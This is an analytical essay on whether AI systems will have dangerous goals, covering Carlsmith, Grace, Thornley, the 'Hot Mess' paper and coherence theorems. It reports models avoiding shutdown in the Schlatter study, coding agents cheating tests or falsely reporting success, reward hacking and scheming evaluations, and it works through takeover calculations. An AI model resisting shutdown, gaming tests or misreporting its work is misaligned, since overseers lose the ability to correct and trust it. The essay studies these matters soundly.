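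He also thinks the misbehavior observed so far doesn't fit the pessimists' picture especially well. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they have mostly been trying to complete the task, trying to be helpful or harmless as they understood it, or playing a recognizable character. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model pursuing a strange long-term goal of its own, though he said this could change fast. On balance, he still expects AI built with current techniques to have somewhat alien motives.

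Some of Soares's critics proposed changing what developers reward. Suppose developers want an AI that can carry out a six-month project. They could let it work for six months and reward it according to the outcome, which might teach it to care about outcomes six months away. Or a human could rate each hour of work by how sensible it seemed as a step toward the objective. An AI that learned from these ratings would be more likely to want each hour's work to look good to the rater, and less likely to care about the result of the whole project.

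This method also provides more feedback, because six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours and so yields roughly 1,000 hourly ratings but only one outcome. However, the AI can't easily become better at long projects than its raters are at recognizing good steps. The person who suggested the method granted that it might perform much worse than training on outcomes, but said that nobody had shown this. There is also a real risk that an AI that wants good ratings will learn to mislead its raters, but if it only cares about the next hour's rating, it has much less reason to spend months preparing to take over.

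Even if Soares is right that training rarely produces exactly the intended goal, a slightly different goal may be harmless. If developers want a coding agent to write a working program but the agent wants its tests to pass, it will sometimes cheat on the tests. People can discover this and correct it. The wrong goal threatens everyone only if it gives the AI a lasting reason to prevent people from correcting it.

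### Whether correction counts as an obstacle

For the last premise, Soares argues that by the time people discover that the AI is pursuing the wrong target, they will have built something that excels at noticing and removing obstacles, and that they become another obstacle when they try to shut it down. Of the five premises, this one has the least argument behind it, and most of Carlsmith's review is about it.

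Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an AI might come to have long-term goals of the dangerous kind. The first is by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that an AI with a large and complicated mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this assumes a large mixture, and that an AI could instead have a few odd motives or only one. Like Thorstad, he also points out that an AI with some reason to take over might still decide not to. It would have to weigh that reason against its chances of failing and any aversion it had to the methods involved.

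A made-up calculation shows how much an AI's willingness to attempt a takeover can depend on its chance of success and its aversion to disobeying. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed one at −5, and following its instructions at 0. With a 1 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 5, or about −4 points, so the AI won't try. With a 99 percent chance, an attempt is worth almost 99 points. The AI becomes willing to try once the chance passes about 5 percent. If an aversion to disobeying subtracts 10 points from any attempt, that threshold rises to about 14 percent. If the aversion subtracts more than 100 points, the AI won't try even when success is certain.

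Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would be so easy for an AI that any ambition at all would be enough to motivate it. They may be right about a vastly superhuman AI. He is more interested in the less powerful systems that will come first, which could help with safety research and whose options people can still restrict.

Alternatively, developers might give AI long-term goals on purpose, because customers want results that take years. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously. But a business that wants an AI to increase its profits over the next five years has no use for one that cares about the next billion years. And he suggests that most customers want an AI that starts and stops pursuing such results when they tell it to.

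He thinks the best model for this is a person who refuses to lie. Such a person checks whether what they are about to say is a lie, and doesn't say it if it is. They aren't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number they tell over a lifetime, so they won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five next year. An AI could follow instructions in the same way. It would check whether each possible action follows its instructions, and it would obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't follow any more instructions once switched off. It could still plan years ahead and work around obstacles whenever its instructions required that. In this respect it would satisfy premise 2, but premise 5 would be false of it.

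Yudkowsky has said that willingness to accept correction runs against the structure of anything good at optimizing. He told Ngo that perhaps nobody could see this without repeatedly trying to design an agent that lets people press its shutdown button and watching each design fail. The agents in this exercise all maximize a fixed numerical measure of how good outcomes are. Carlsmith thinks this choice has narrowed the research too much, because refusing to lie, or obeying an order now, doesn't fit naturally into maximizing such a measure.

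Carlsmith accepts a simpler version of the worry. An AI that refuses to break the law will, other things being equal, make less money than one that doesn't, so its refusal conflicts with the pursuit of profit. If it is strongly motivated to make money, it may look for a way to get the same result as the crime that the prohibition doesn't quite cover. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor. Similarly, an AI that won't lie might find a way to take over without lying. The more methods an AI has available, the less any particular prohibition will help. Carlsmith calls relying on such refusals in smarter-than-human AI extremely dangerous, and is alarmed that anyone might need to try.

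His review also shows that the takeover itself depends little on premise 4. If an AI has long-term goals and can take control easily, it has a reason to do so even when its goals are exactly the ones humans would choose after careful thought. Those goals would make the future good afterward, but people would still have lost control. The critical question for premise 5 is therefore whether training can produce a reliable refusal that persists alongside a strong drive to get results, and no definition of wanting answers that question.

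### Persistence on long tasks

If Soares is right that wanting and long-task ability go together, agents that persist and adapt should also do better on long tasks. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tested something close to this in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They hypothesized that long-task performance depends on simpler abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and created small, automatically generated tests for these. They compared agents' results on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub.

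The researchers based one test of adaptability on developmental psychology, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the small tests took only about 10 steps, yet its results closely tracked those of many tests that took hundreds. The researchers' predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and they want to test more models. A correlation measured on only a few models is imprecise. With ten models, for instance, a measured correlation of 0.95 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. Picking the best of several tests also tends to overstate its correlation.

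These results fit premise 2, but also most other views. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests of ability will correlate. The tests also measure whether an agent can change its approach when circumstances change, an ability that obedient and rebellious agents need equally.

Simple tests of this kind may also fail to warn of dangerous behavior. In May 2024 the AI safety organization Apollo Research built tests of whether agents could reason about themselves and about other minds. The tests were meant to give early warning of scheming, in which an AI covertly works against the people in charge of it. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that they poorly predicted how models did on the later scheming tests.

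*Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark from November 2026, shows in more detail how agents fail on long projects. It contains 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step after the first builds on code the agent itself wrote or changed. Nine leading models tried every task four times each. They often passed individual steps but seldom completed a whole task. When they failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

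Soares could reasonably cite this in his favor, since these agents fail partly because they don't keep going until the job is done. But they also fail because small errors add up. An agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right would complete a 10-step task only about 35 percent of the time, even if it never gave up. Developers who want to sell coding agents have a strong reason to fix both problems, but more persistence will help only with the first.

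### Whether errors become less coherent

Premises 4 and 5 together predict a failure in which a capable AI steadily pursues the wrong thing. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that this fear assumes a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent". He observed that humans are the smartest creatures around, yet their behavior is inconsistent and self-defeating.

He and others later tried to measure this in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

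error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and approaches 1 as the failures become inconsistent.

For example, suppose a programming task has ten automatic tests. One agent always passes the same five and always fails the other five. Its average error is 0.5 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent passes each test half the time, at random. Its average error is also 0.5, but 0.25 comes from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

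The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, on SWE-bench, and on questions about how an AI would behave in safety-related situations. Errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into a longer half and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were clearly less coherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

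This is evidence against a simple version of the pessimists' picture, at least for the models of mid-2025, whose errors on long tasks mostly didn't go in one consistent direction. It isn't evidence against premise 2, because Soares's claim is about what it takes to succeed, and the measure only describes failures. One of the researchers explained in answer to critics that the measure is separate from how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

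The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a writer using the name RobertM. He accepted the result about task length but objected that "incoherence" suggests much more than the measure captures. By that measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. An extremely capable AI with tiny variance and even less bias would count as very incoherent, but would still be dangerous to anyone it was working against. One of the researchers agreed in the discussion that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team then revised its summary.

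RobertM also complained that the method assumes that an AI does not hide its intentions. A researcher replied that an AI that did so would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. The arithmetic suggests that whether it does depends on how often the AI acts on those intentions. Suppose an agent sabotages one run in 100, always in the same way, and passes its test in the other 99. Its average error is 0.01, of which bias contributes 0.0001 and variance 0.0099, so its error-incoherence is 99 percent, the same as if it had failed at random in one run in 100.

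*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers another explanation for the difference between long and short attempts. A short chain of reasoning may be able to make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one can justify more. If so, the pattern comes from the questions, not the models. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as one thing, because different kinds of inconsistent failure have different causes and remedies.

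The results on model size are less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Pessimists expect the opposite, that an AI will become good at pursuing targets before it has the right one. But the networks were copying correct examples with a single clear target, so they had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

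One participant in the discussion thought the measure still bears on the argument, because a highly skilled system with the wrong goal would normally choose the best action for that goal, so its failures should resemble one another. Inconsistent failures therefore count somewhat against the idea that skill outpaces alignment. The same participant considered the paper extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

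Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so a model that learned exactly what they rewarded would also do what they wanted. When developers reward the wrong thing, they expect better models to pursue it more consistently, and they conclude that research on this problem should get relatively more attention.

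## Which conclusions hold on every reasonable definition

People who disagree about what a word means can still agree on a conclusion that uses it if the conclusion is true on every reasonable definition. They can check this without choosing a definition. Philosophers call this method supervaluation, and they developed it for much simpler words than "goal".

### Bald men and heaps

Yul Brynner was bald and Mick Jagger isn't, but a man with thinning hair may be a borderline case. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) proposed that a sentence with a vague word such as "bald" is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word completely exact (a "precisification"). The sentence is false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise it is neither true nor false.

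Suppose people would accept any cutoff for baldness between 1,000 and 30,000 hairs. A man with 500 hairs is bald, because he falls below every acceptable cutoff. If Herbert has 15,000, some cutoffs make him bald and others don't, so "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false. But "Herbert is either bald or not bald" is true, because it holds at every cutoff.

The method also deals with an old puzzle that Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, traces to Eubulides of Miletus (around 400 BCE). The first premise is that ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and the second is that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Together they imply that a single grain is a heap. On Fine's account the second premise is false, because wherever someone puts the cutoff, there is one grain whose removal turns a heap into something else, though which grain it is depends on the cutoff.

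Fine noticed that sentences about borderline cases can still be logically connected. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever we draw the line between the two colors, the blob falls on only one side of it.

Égré observes that the exact meanings of a vague word are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", while those of an ambiguous word, such as "bat", are usually far apart. People use "goal" for a pattern in behavior, for something inside a network and for part of an observer's description, so it seems to be ambiguous as well as vague, which makes it harder to handle than "bald". Fine's test works for ambiguous words too, but only if each word keeps one meaning throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*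 gives an example of an argument that fails because "child" changes meaning: no child should work, everybody is somebody's child, so nobody should work.

### Five meanings of "goal"

Five definitions cover most of what people in this debate mean by saying that an AI has a goal.

1. Expected utility: the AI always takes the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its value to the AI, then add up the results.
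2. Behaviorist wanting: Soares's sense, in which the AI reliably produces some outcome despite obstacles.
3. Internal objective: the AI contains a representation of what it is aiming for and searches for options that score well by it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a definition of this kind in 2019.
4. Best predictor: the AI's goal is whatever an observer should assume it is pursuing in order to predict it best. Dennett and Rajcic and Søgaard hold views of this kind.
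5. Reward-seeking: training has given the AI a tendency to seek reward.

Hanson's objection to optimization also applies to the first definition. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) note in *Robustness and Resource Control* that nearly any behavior can count as maximizing expected utility, so the definition is useful only if the AI's values concern outcomes in the world that someone could recognize as an aim. Since no physical system can always work out the best action, as Grace points out, an AI only has to come close to maximizing expected utility to meet the definition.

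Each row of the table assumes a very capable AI that has a goal in the sense given in that row. "Yes" means the conclusion follows from this assumption, and "if" introduces an extra condition for it to follow. "No" means the conclusion doesn't follow even if the conditions in the rest of the row hold, though it could still be true for other reasons.

| Meaning of "goal" | Some systems will work around obstacles | They will seek resources | They will resist shutdown | Their goals will differ from those intended | Extinction is near certain |
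|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | If more resources keep helping | If it prefers what happens when it stays on | If training misses its target | No |
| Behaviorist wanting | Yes | If resources are the best way past its obstacles | If an order to stop is an obstacle to it | If training misses its target | No |
| Internal objective | Yes | If its search covers the wider world | If its search covers its own shutdown | If training misses its target | No |
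| Best predictor | Yes | If that assumption predicts best | If that assumption predicts best | Yes, at least slightly | No |
| Reward-seeking | Yes | If resources bring more reward | If more reward is still to come | Yes | No |

The first conclusion is modest because it covers only some systems. It is true by definition under behaviorist wanting. An AI that picks the best available action will take another route when somebody closes the first, as a chess engine does when its opponent blocks an attack. A capable reward-seeker will do the same to get its reward. Under the fourth definition, assuming a goal helps an observer predict a system mainly when the system reaches the same result by different routes, since otherwise a list of its habits would predict it just as well.

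#### Resources

"Power" is ambiguous too. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish control over resources that matter to humanity from being well placed to reach one's own goal whatever happens. A traveler with taxi money has more power in the second sense than one who will be stuck if the bus breaks down. Any capable planner has a reason to want this second kind of power, but how to get it depends on the goal. Money isn't much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and being President of the United States would get in the way of a baseball career. So an AI that wants something in the behaviorist sense will seek resources only if they are a good way to overcome the obstacles it faces.

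The case is stronger for an AI that maximizes expected utility. Grace thinks many such AIs would want to control practically everything. Red cubes could satisfy both an AI that wanted everything to be red and one that wanted everything to be a cube, but the two would still compete for energy if there wasn't enough for both projects. She makes exceptions for AIs that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future.

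An AI with an internal objective can seek resources only if it can consider acquiring them, which a chess engine can't. A reward-seeker that gets one score at the end of each conversation has little use for a power station, unless the station would help it raise or protect its scores. On the best-predictor definition, we can't deduce whether an AI will seek resources from the fact that it has a goal. We have to see what it does, and nobody has yet seen what an AI does when it could take control of the world's resources.

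#### Shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that is relevant to the first row. Under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

Thorstad also describes his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it on command. The dog would rather eat it unless Thorstad tells it not to. The dog may well have got past a fence and a hedge to reach the food, so it can want the food in the behaviorist sense without treating the order as another obstacle.

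An AI with an internal objective may be harder to judge. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such a system may comply because doing so serves its objective for the moment. Its compliance in tests would then be weak evidence of what it will do later.

A reward-seeker can't get reward once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on while there is more reward to come. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an odder case, in which people want an AI to shut itself down but training has led it to value the steps toward shutting down as rewards in themselves. The AI may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

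Some experimental evidence bears on the best-predictor definition. Thorstad reports a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 2 percent of the time when the prompt said that shutting down took priority over every other instruction. In separate tests, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

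The description "it finishes its task unless somebody clearly tells it to stop" therefore predicts GPT-5's behavior better than "it wants to stay on", though it fits Grok 4 less well. But none of these tasks could have caused serious harm, and the argument for catastrophe is about an AI that resists shutdown when its own actions are about to cause a disaster. Thorstad points out that such a disaster would also ruin many of the goals an AI might have. For example, an AI that wants a shop to make money needs customers.

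#### Unintended goals

Reward-seeking is the clearest case of a goal that developers didn't intend, because it aims at a high score rather than good work. Thorstad mentions an agent that lost points for each dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. On the best-predictor definition, an observer should include any regular quirk in the goal they attribute to the AI, so that goal will almost certainly differ at least slightly from the intended one. The other three definitions allow the AI's goal to match the intended one exactly, though training is unlikely to be that precise.

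But a small difference may not matter. In Thorstad's example, an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has an unintended goal. The argument for catastrophe requires something far worse, such as an AI that cares much too little about humans losing control, or values something else so much that it outweighs that loss.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, grant that some differences are harmless, and a short calculation shows why. Let U be the true value of each outcome and V the value the AI assigns to it, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks outcome a when the best one was b, then

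U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

If an AI's values are never off by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, it loses at most 2 points by following them. Jenner and Treutlein worry instead about an AI whose values are nearly right for situations people can easily understand but badly wrong elsewhere.

Grace doubts that such errors are likely. A face drawn from memory without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose, and she thinks AI could learn human values about as well. But Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in a weak AI can become very large as it gets smarter. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* gives a reason this could happen. An AI that searches hard for whatever scores best will try options unlike anything in its training, and its values may be wrong about those options. This is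 a good reason to worry about an AI that searches for extreme options, but it applies much less to one that mostly repeats what worked in training. So the definition of "goal" matters here.

#### Extinction

No definition of "goal" makes extinction nearly certain, because extinction also depends on what the AI can do, what people do about it and whether it has any use for them. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI without a body might want humans around to trade with, but might also kill people as a side effect of something else. They estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. Pessimists have separate arguments for a much higher figure, such as the claim that people will get only one try, and those don't rely on a definition of "goal" either.

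Only the first conclusion clearly passes Fine's test. The fourth comes close only if a trivial difference counts. In the other disputed cells, the missing facts are mostly about how much of the world the AI's goal covers, how far into the future the goal extends and how the AI treats orders. An agreed definition could help people state these questions, but they would still need the missing facts to answer them.

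### Grace's objection

Grace summarizes three reasons people give for expecting AI to have goals: customers will pay for AI that pursues goals, training may produce goals by accident, and an AI with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make itself more consistent. She suspects that these pressures don't all favor the same kind of goal-directedness, or the kind that would make an AI dangerous.

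Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward an outcome without taking every opportunity to achieve it. In her example, a household robot reliably tidies the house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It won't look for strange new ways to tidy, and no rule leads it to improve itself. Customers might well prefer this robot. Like Tallinn, she notes that people often prefer others who predictably follow rules. And if a maximizer does terrible damage whenever its aims are slightly wrong, it will probably also do smaller damage that puts buyers off.

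Grace also doubts that fixing inconsistencies always makes an AI more consistent. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency in how it treats oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks changes like this are probably rarer than real improvements, but she isn't sure.

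A small example shows how serious the problem could be. Take three premises:

1. Companies will pay for AI with goals.
2. Today's training methods produce AI with goals.
3. AI with goals resists being switched off.

They seem to imply that companies will pay for AI that is built with today's methods and resists being switched off. Suppose "goal" can mean a task, a mission or a stray aim. A task is something the AI works on until it finishes or its user stops it. A mission is a permanent aim that the AI's owner chose, and a stray aim is a permanent aim that nobody chose. The entries below assume, as pessimists do, that training leaves AI with permanent aims but can't yet give it the ones its owner wants. The entries also assume that permanent aims lead AI to resist being switched off.

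| Premise | Task | Mission | Stray aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will pay for it | True | True | False |
| Today's training produces it | True | False | True |
| AI that has it resists being switched off | False | True | True |

Each premise is true on two of the three definitions, but no definition makes all three true. If three experts each used a different definition, a majority would accept each premise, although no expert could accept all three. The chance that all three premises are true in the same sense is zero, but someone who thought the definitions equally likely to be right might give each premise a two-thirds chance and multiply to get 8/27, or about 30 percent. The blob example has the same structure, since each of its two sentences is neither true nor false but the two together are false.

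The example proves that an argument can fail in this way even when every premise looks fairly good, but it doesn't prove that the pessimists' argument fails this way. They can reply that companies will pay for AI that is good at tasks and get stray aims along with it. That version uses its terms consistently, but it depends on the further claim that training for tasks also produces stray aims.

### The published replies

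Jenner and Treutlein answer Grace by using one behavioral definition throughout, on which an AI is goal-directed if it fairly reliably makes sure that some objective is achieved. They accept that an AI can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But if all of humanity has been unable to achieve the objective, they say, it is almost a tautology that the AI must find new and strange ways to do it. They think most of those ways include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make objectives harder. For example, an AI might win an election safely by placing advertisements well, but winning becomes harder once the other side has a similar AI.

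This reply avoids the equivocation, but "most ways" is a weak point. Even if most possible routes to a hard objective are dangerous, training doesn't pick one at random. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which humanity had been unable to do, and they did it by finding proofs. Preventing all disease would require far more action in the world, so the worry is more reasonable there. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that their view of which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous rests on fuzzy intuitions.

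*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that the first very capable AIs may be pseudo-agents. It argues that an AI that keeps rewriting itself will continue until it sees nothing worth changing, and that by then it will be a maximizer. It also allows that if many pseudo-agents build one another's successors in an ordinary economy, customers' demand for trustworthy products may keep them from becoming maximizers. On this view, Grace's objection fails only if AI improves itself explosively. Even then, an AI could want no further changes to itself and still care only about the near future, though *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* expects long-term aims to grow as an AI modifies itself.

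The two replies define a goal differently. Jenner and Treutlein define it by results, while *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* says that a superintelligent AI has a goal if it searches powerfully through its model of the world. Each reply can be right under its own definition, but a reader who takes one premise from the first and another from the second will make the mistake that Grace suspected.

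### One definition throughout

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the charge that they change definitions simply by keeping to the behavioral sense of wanting in *Resources for Chapter 3* of their online supplement. In that sense, wanting amounts to robust steering toward an outcome. Customers will pay for robust steering, training can produce it, and an AI that has enough of it will get past people in its way.

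*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. If the objection is to the word, it isn't very strong, because the definition doesn't require an AI to have real desires.

The harder problem is that steering comes in degrees. Customers will pay for an AI that gets around error messages and missing files, but only a much stronger kind of steering includes getting around the AI's owner. The pessimists' single definition covers both, so an argument can start with the weaker kind and end with the stronger without changing its terms. Christiano raises much the same objection when he accuses Soares of shifting between two senses of wanting.

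The reasoning can then resemble the sorites paradox about the heap, because it relies on many small steps that each seem plausible. The first step is that an AI that can get around a hundred kinds of obstacle can get around one more. Repeating this step eventually leads to the claim that the AI can get around a person with an off switch. A pessimist might answer that the same skill works on every obstacle, but having that skill doesn't determine how the AI responds to orders.

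### Who decides which definitions are reasonable

Supervaluation requires a list of admissible precisifications, and nobody has a good rule for making one. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, calls the question of which precisifications are admissible notoriously difficult, and Fine's formal theory takes admissibility for granted. For "bald" this hardly matters, because any competent speaker can reject a cutoff of a million hairs. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, people judge precisifications by how simple and fruitful they are and how well they preserve ordinary usage. An economist, a biologist and a programmer could apply those standards to "goal" and each accept different precisifications.

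The choice of definitions also affects which conclusions hold on all of them. Adding a definition can only reduce the number of such conclusions, so a critic could defeat almost any claim about goals by insisting on a definition under which thermostats have them. Removing definitions has the opposite effect, so a pessimist could guarantee the conclusion that AI with goals resists shutdown by accepting only definitions of goals that require such resistance.

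People could agree on the list of reasonable definitions before they look at the conclusions. They could exclude any definition under which a rock has a goal or a hungry dog looking for food has none, and any that includes the conclusion under dispute. Several definitions would probably remain, including most of the five in the table.

Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness. But pessimists can choose a definition without anyone else's approval, and if they keep to it, as Yudkowsky and Soares can with robust steering, they don't need a theory of vagueness.

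## What theorems about rational choice and power-seeking establish

Expected utility is an obvious candidate for a pessimist who wants one exact definition of a goal, because mathematicians have proved a great deal about it. Coherence theorems are supposed to show that any sufficiently capable agent will maximize expected utility, and power-seeking theorems are supposed to show that most such agents will try to gain power. If both showed this without doubtful assumptions, pessimists could reject a design for a capable but harmless AI as confidently as physicists reject a design for an engine that exceeds Carnot's limit.

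### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. It pays a trader $1 to swap the apple for a banana, another $1 to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. It now has an apple again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades.

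Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines whether such cases can establish requirements of rationality. Defending a requirement this way requires showing that an otherwise rational agent that violates it would sometimes pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand which offers were coming. In 2026, philosophers were still extending the method to agents that prefer known odds to unknown ones.

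Yudkowsky draws a much larger conclusion. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) quotes him comparing the relevant results to many spotlights that all shine on one mathematical structure. Yudkowsky argues that we can view an agent as maximizing expected utility unless it defeats itself by running in circles or throwing away things it wants.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky said that people would grasp the idea only by taking an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, working out how to get money out of it, and repeating the exercise a few dozen times. Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honor leads it to turn money down. Yudkowsky thought an observer could often see a concept like honor as helping the agent toward some destination, even if the agent doesn't see it that way. Ngo also asked whether the predictive successes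 of economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space program was much deeper evidence, so his confidence doesn't rest on theorems alone.

Thornley sets out the argument from coherence as follows.

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
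2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

### Why the conclusion may be empty

The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected in 2018, much as Levinstein and Rushing did later, that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function, so the conclusion tells us almost nothing. Let h be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does, and define

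u(h) = 1 if the agent acts throughout h exactly as it would in fact act, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever an agent does, its behavior maximizes some utility function over histories. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories containing those twitches and 0 to all others, but this gives no reason to expect it to seize power stations.

Even the fruit trader's victim passes this test, since it might enjoy trading in circles. For the money pump to show that the victim has lost something, we have to assume that it cares only about which fruit and how much money it has. No utility function then fits its choices. But that assumption is a claim about the agent's goals, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

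Developers supply part of the pressure toward consistent choices. If a company uses an AI to buy fruit, and the AI keeps paying for trades that leave it with the fruit it started with, the company will train it to stop. This is a reason to expect consistent choices about fruit and money in situations the company checks, but not to expect the AI to have preferences about what the world will be like in a hundred years.

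In a comment on Thornley's essay, Shah says that people can't argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone and must also argue that the AI will be goal-directed. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this that don't use coherence. His objection removes one argument for the informal claim but is not a reason to think the claim is false.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's objection is to the first premise, which he says no theorem establishes. The most famous result in the area is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

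- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that it gets the same thing in both cases if the chance fails.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

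This theorem doesn't address exploitation, but the complete class theorem comes closer. Under that theorem, a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that a capable agent must have complete preferences.

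Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can violate this even though it always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, as it would with one of two equal piles of cash. But the extra dollar may well make no difference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one gap can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

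An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the agent owns the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may trade the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the same egg with a scratch, so it may trade again. It then has a scratched egg when it could have kept an unscratched one.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the perfect egg, it refuses the scratched one and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the scratched egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy always works this way, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

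Yudkowsky objected that if an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a cycle, and the agent would have no reason to refuse. But Thornley's policy does give it a reason. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of something powerful that is incoherent but not dominated. Otherwise, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which no trader can exploit because it wants nothing. Another participant described an agent that collects apples and bananas and prefers one basket to another only if it contains at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. This agent has no preference between three apples with one banana and one apple with three bananas. If it also follows Thornley's policy, a trader can't lead it to a basket worse than one it has turned down, and it still has a reason to gather fruit.

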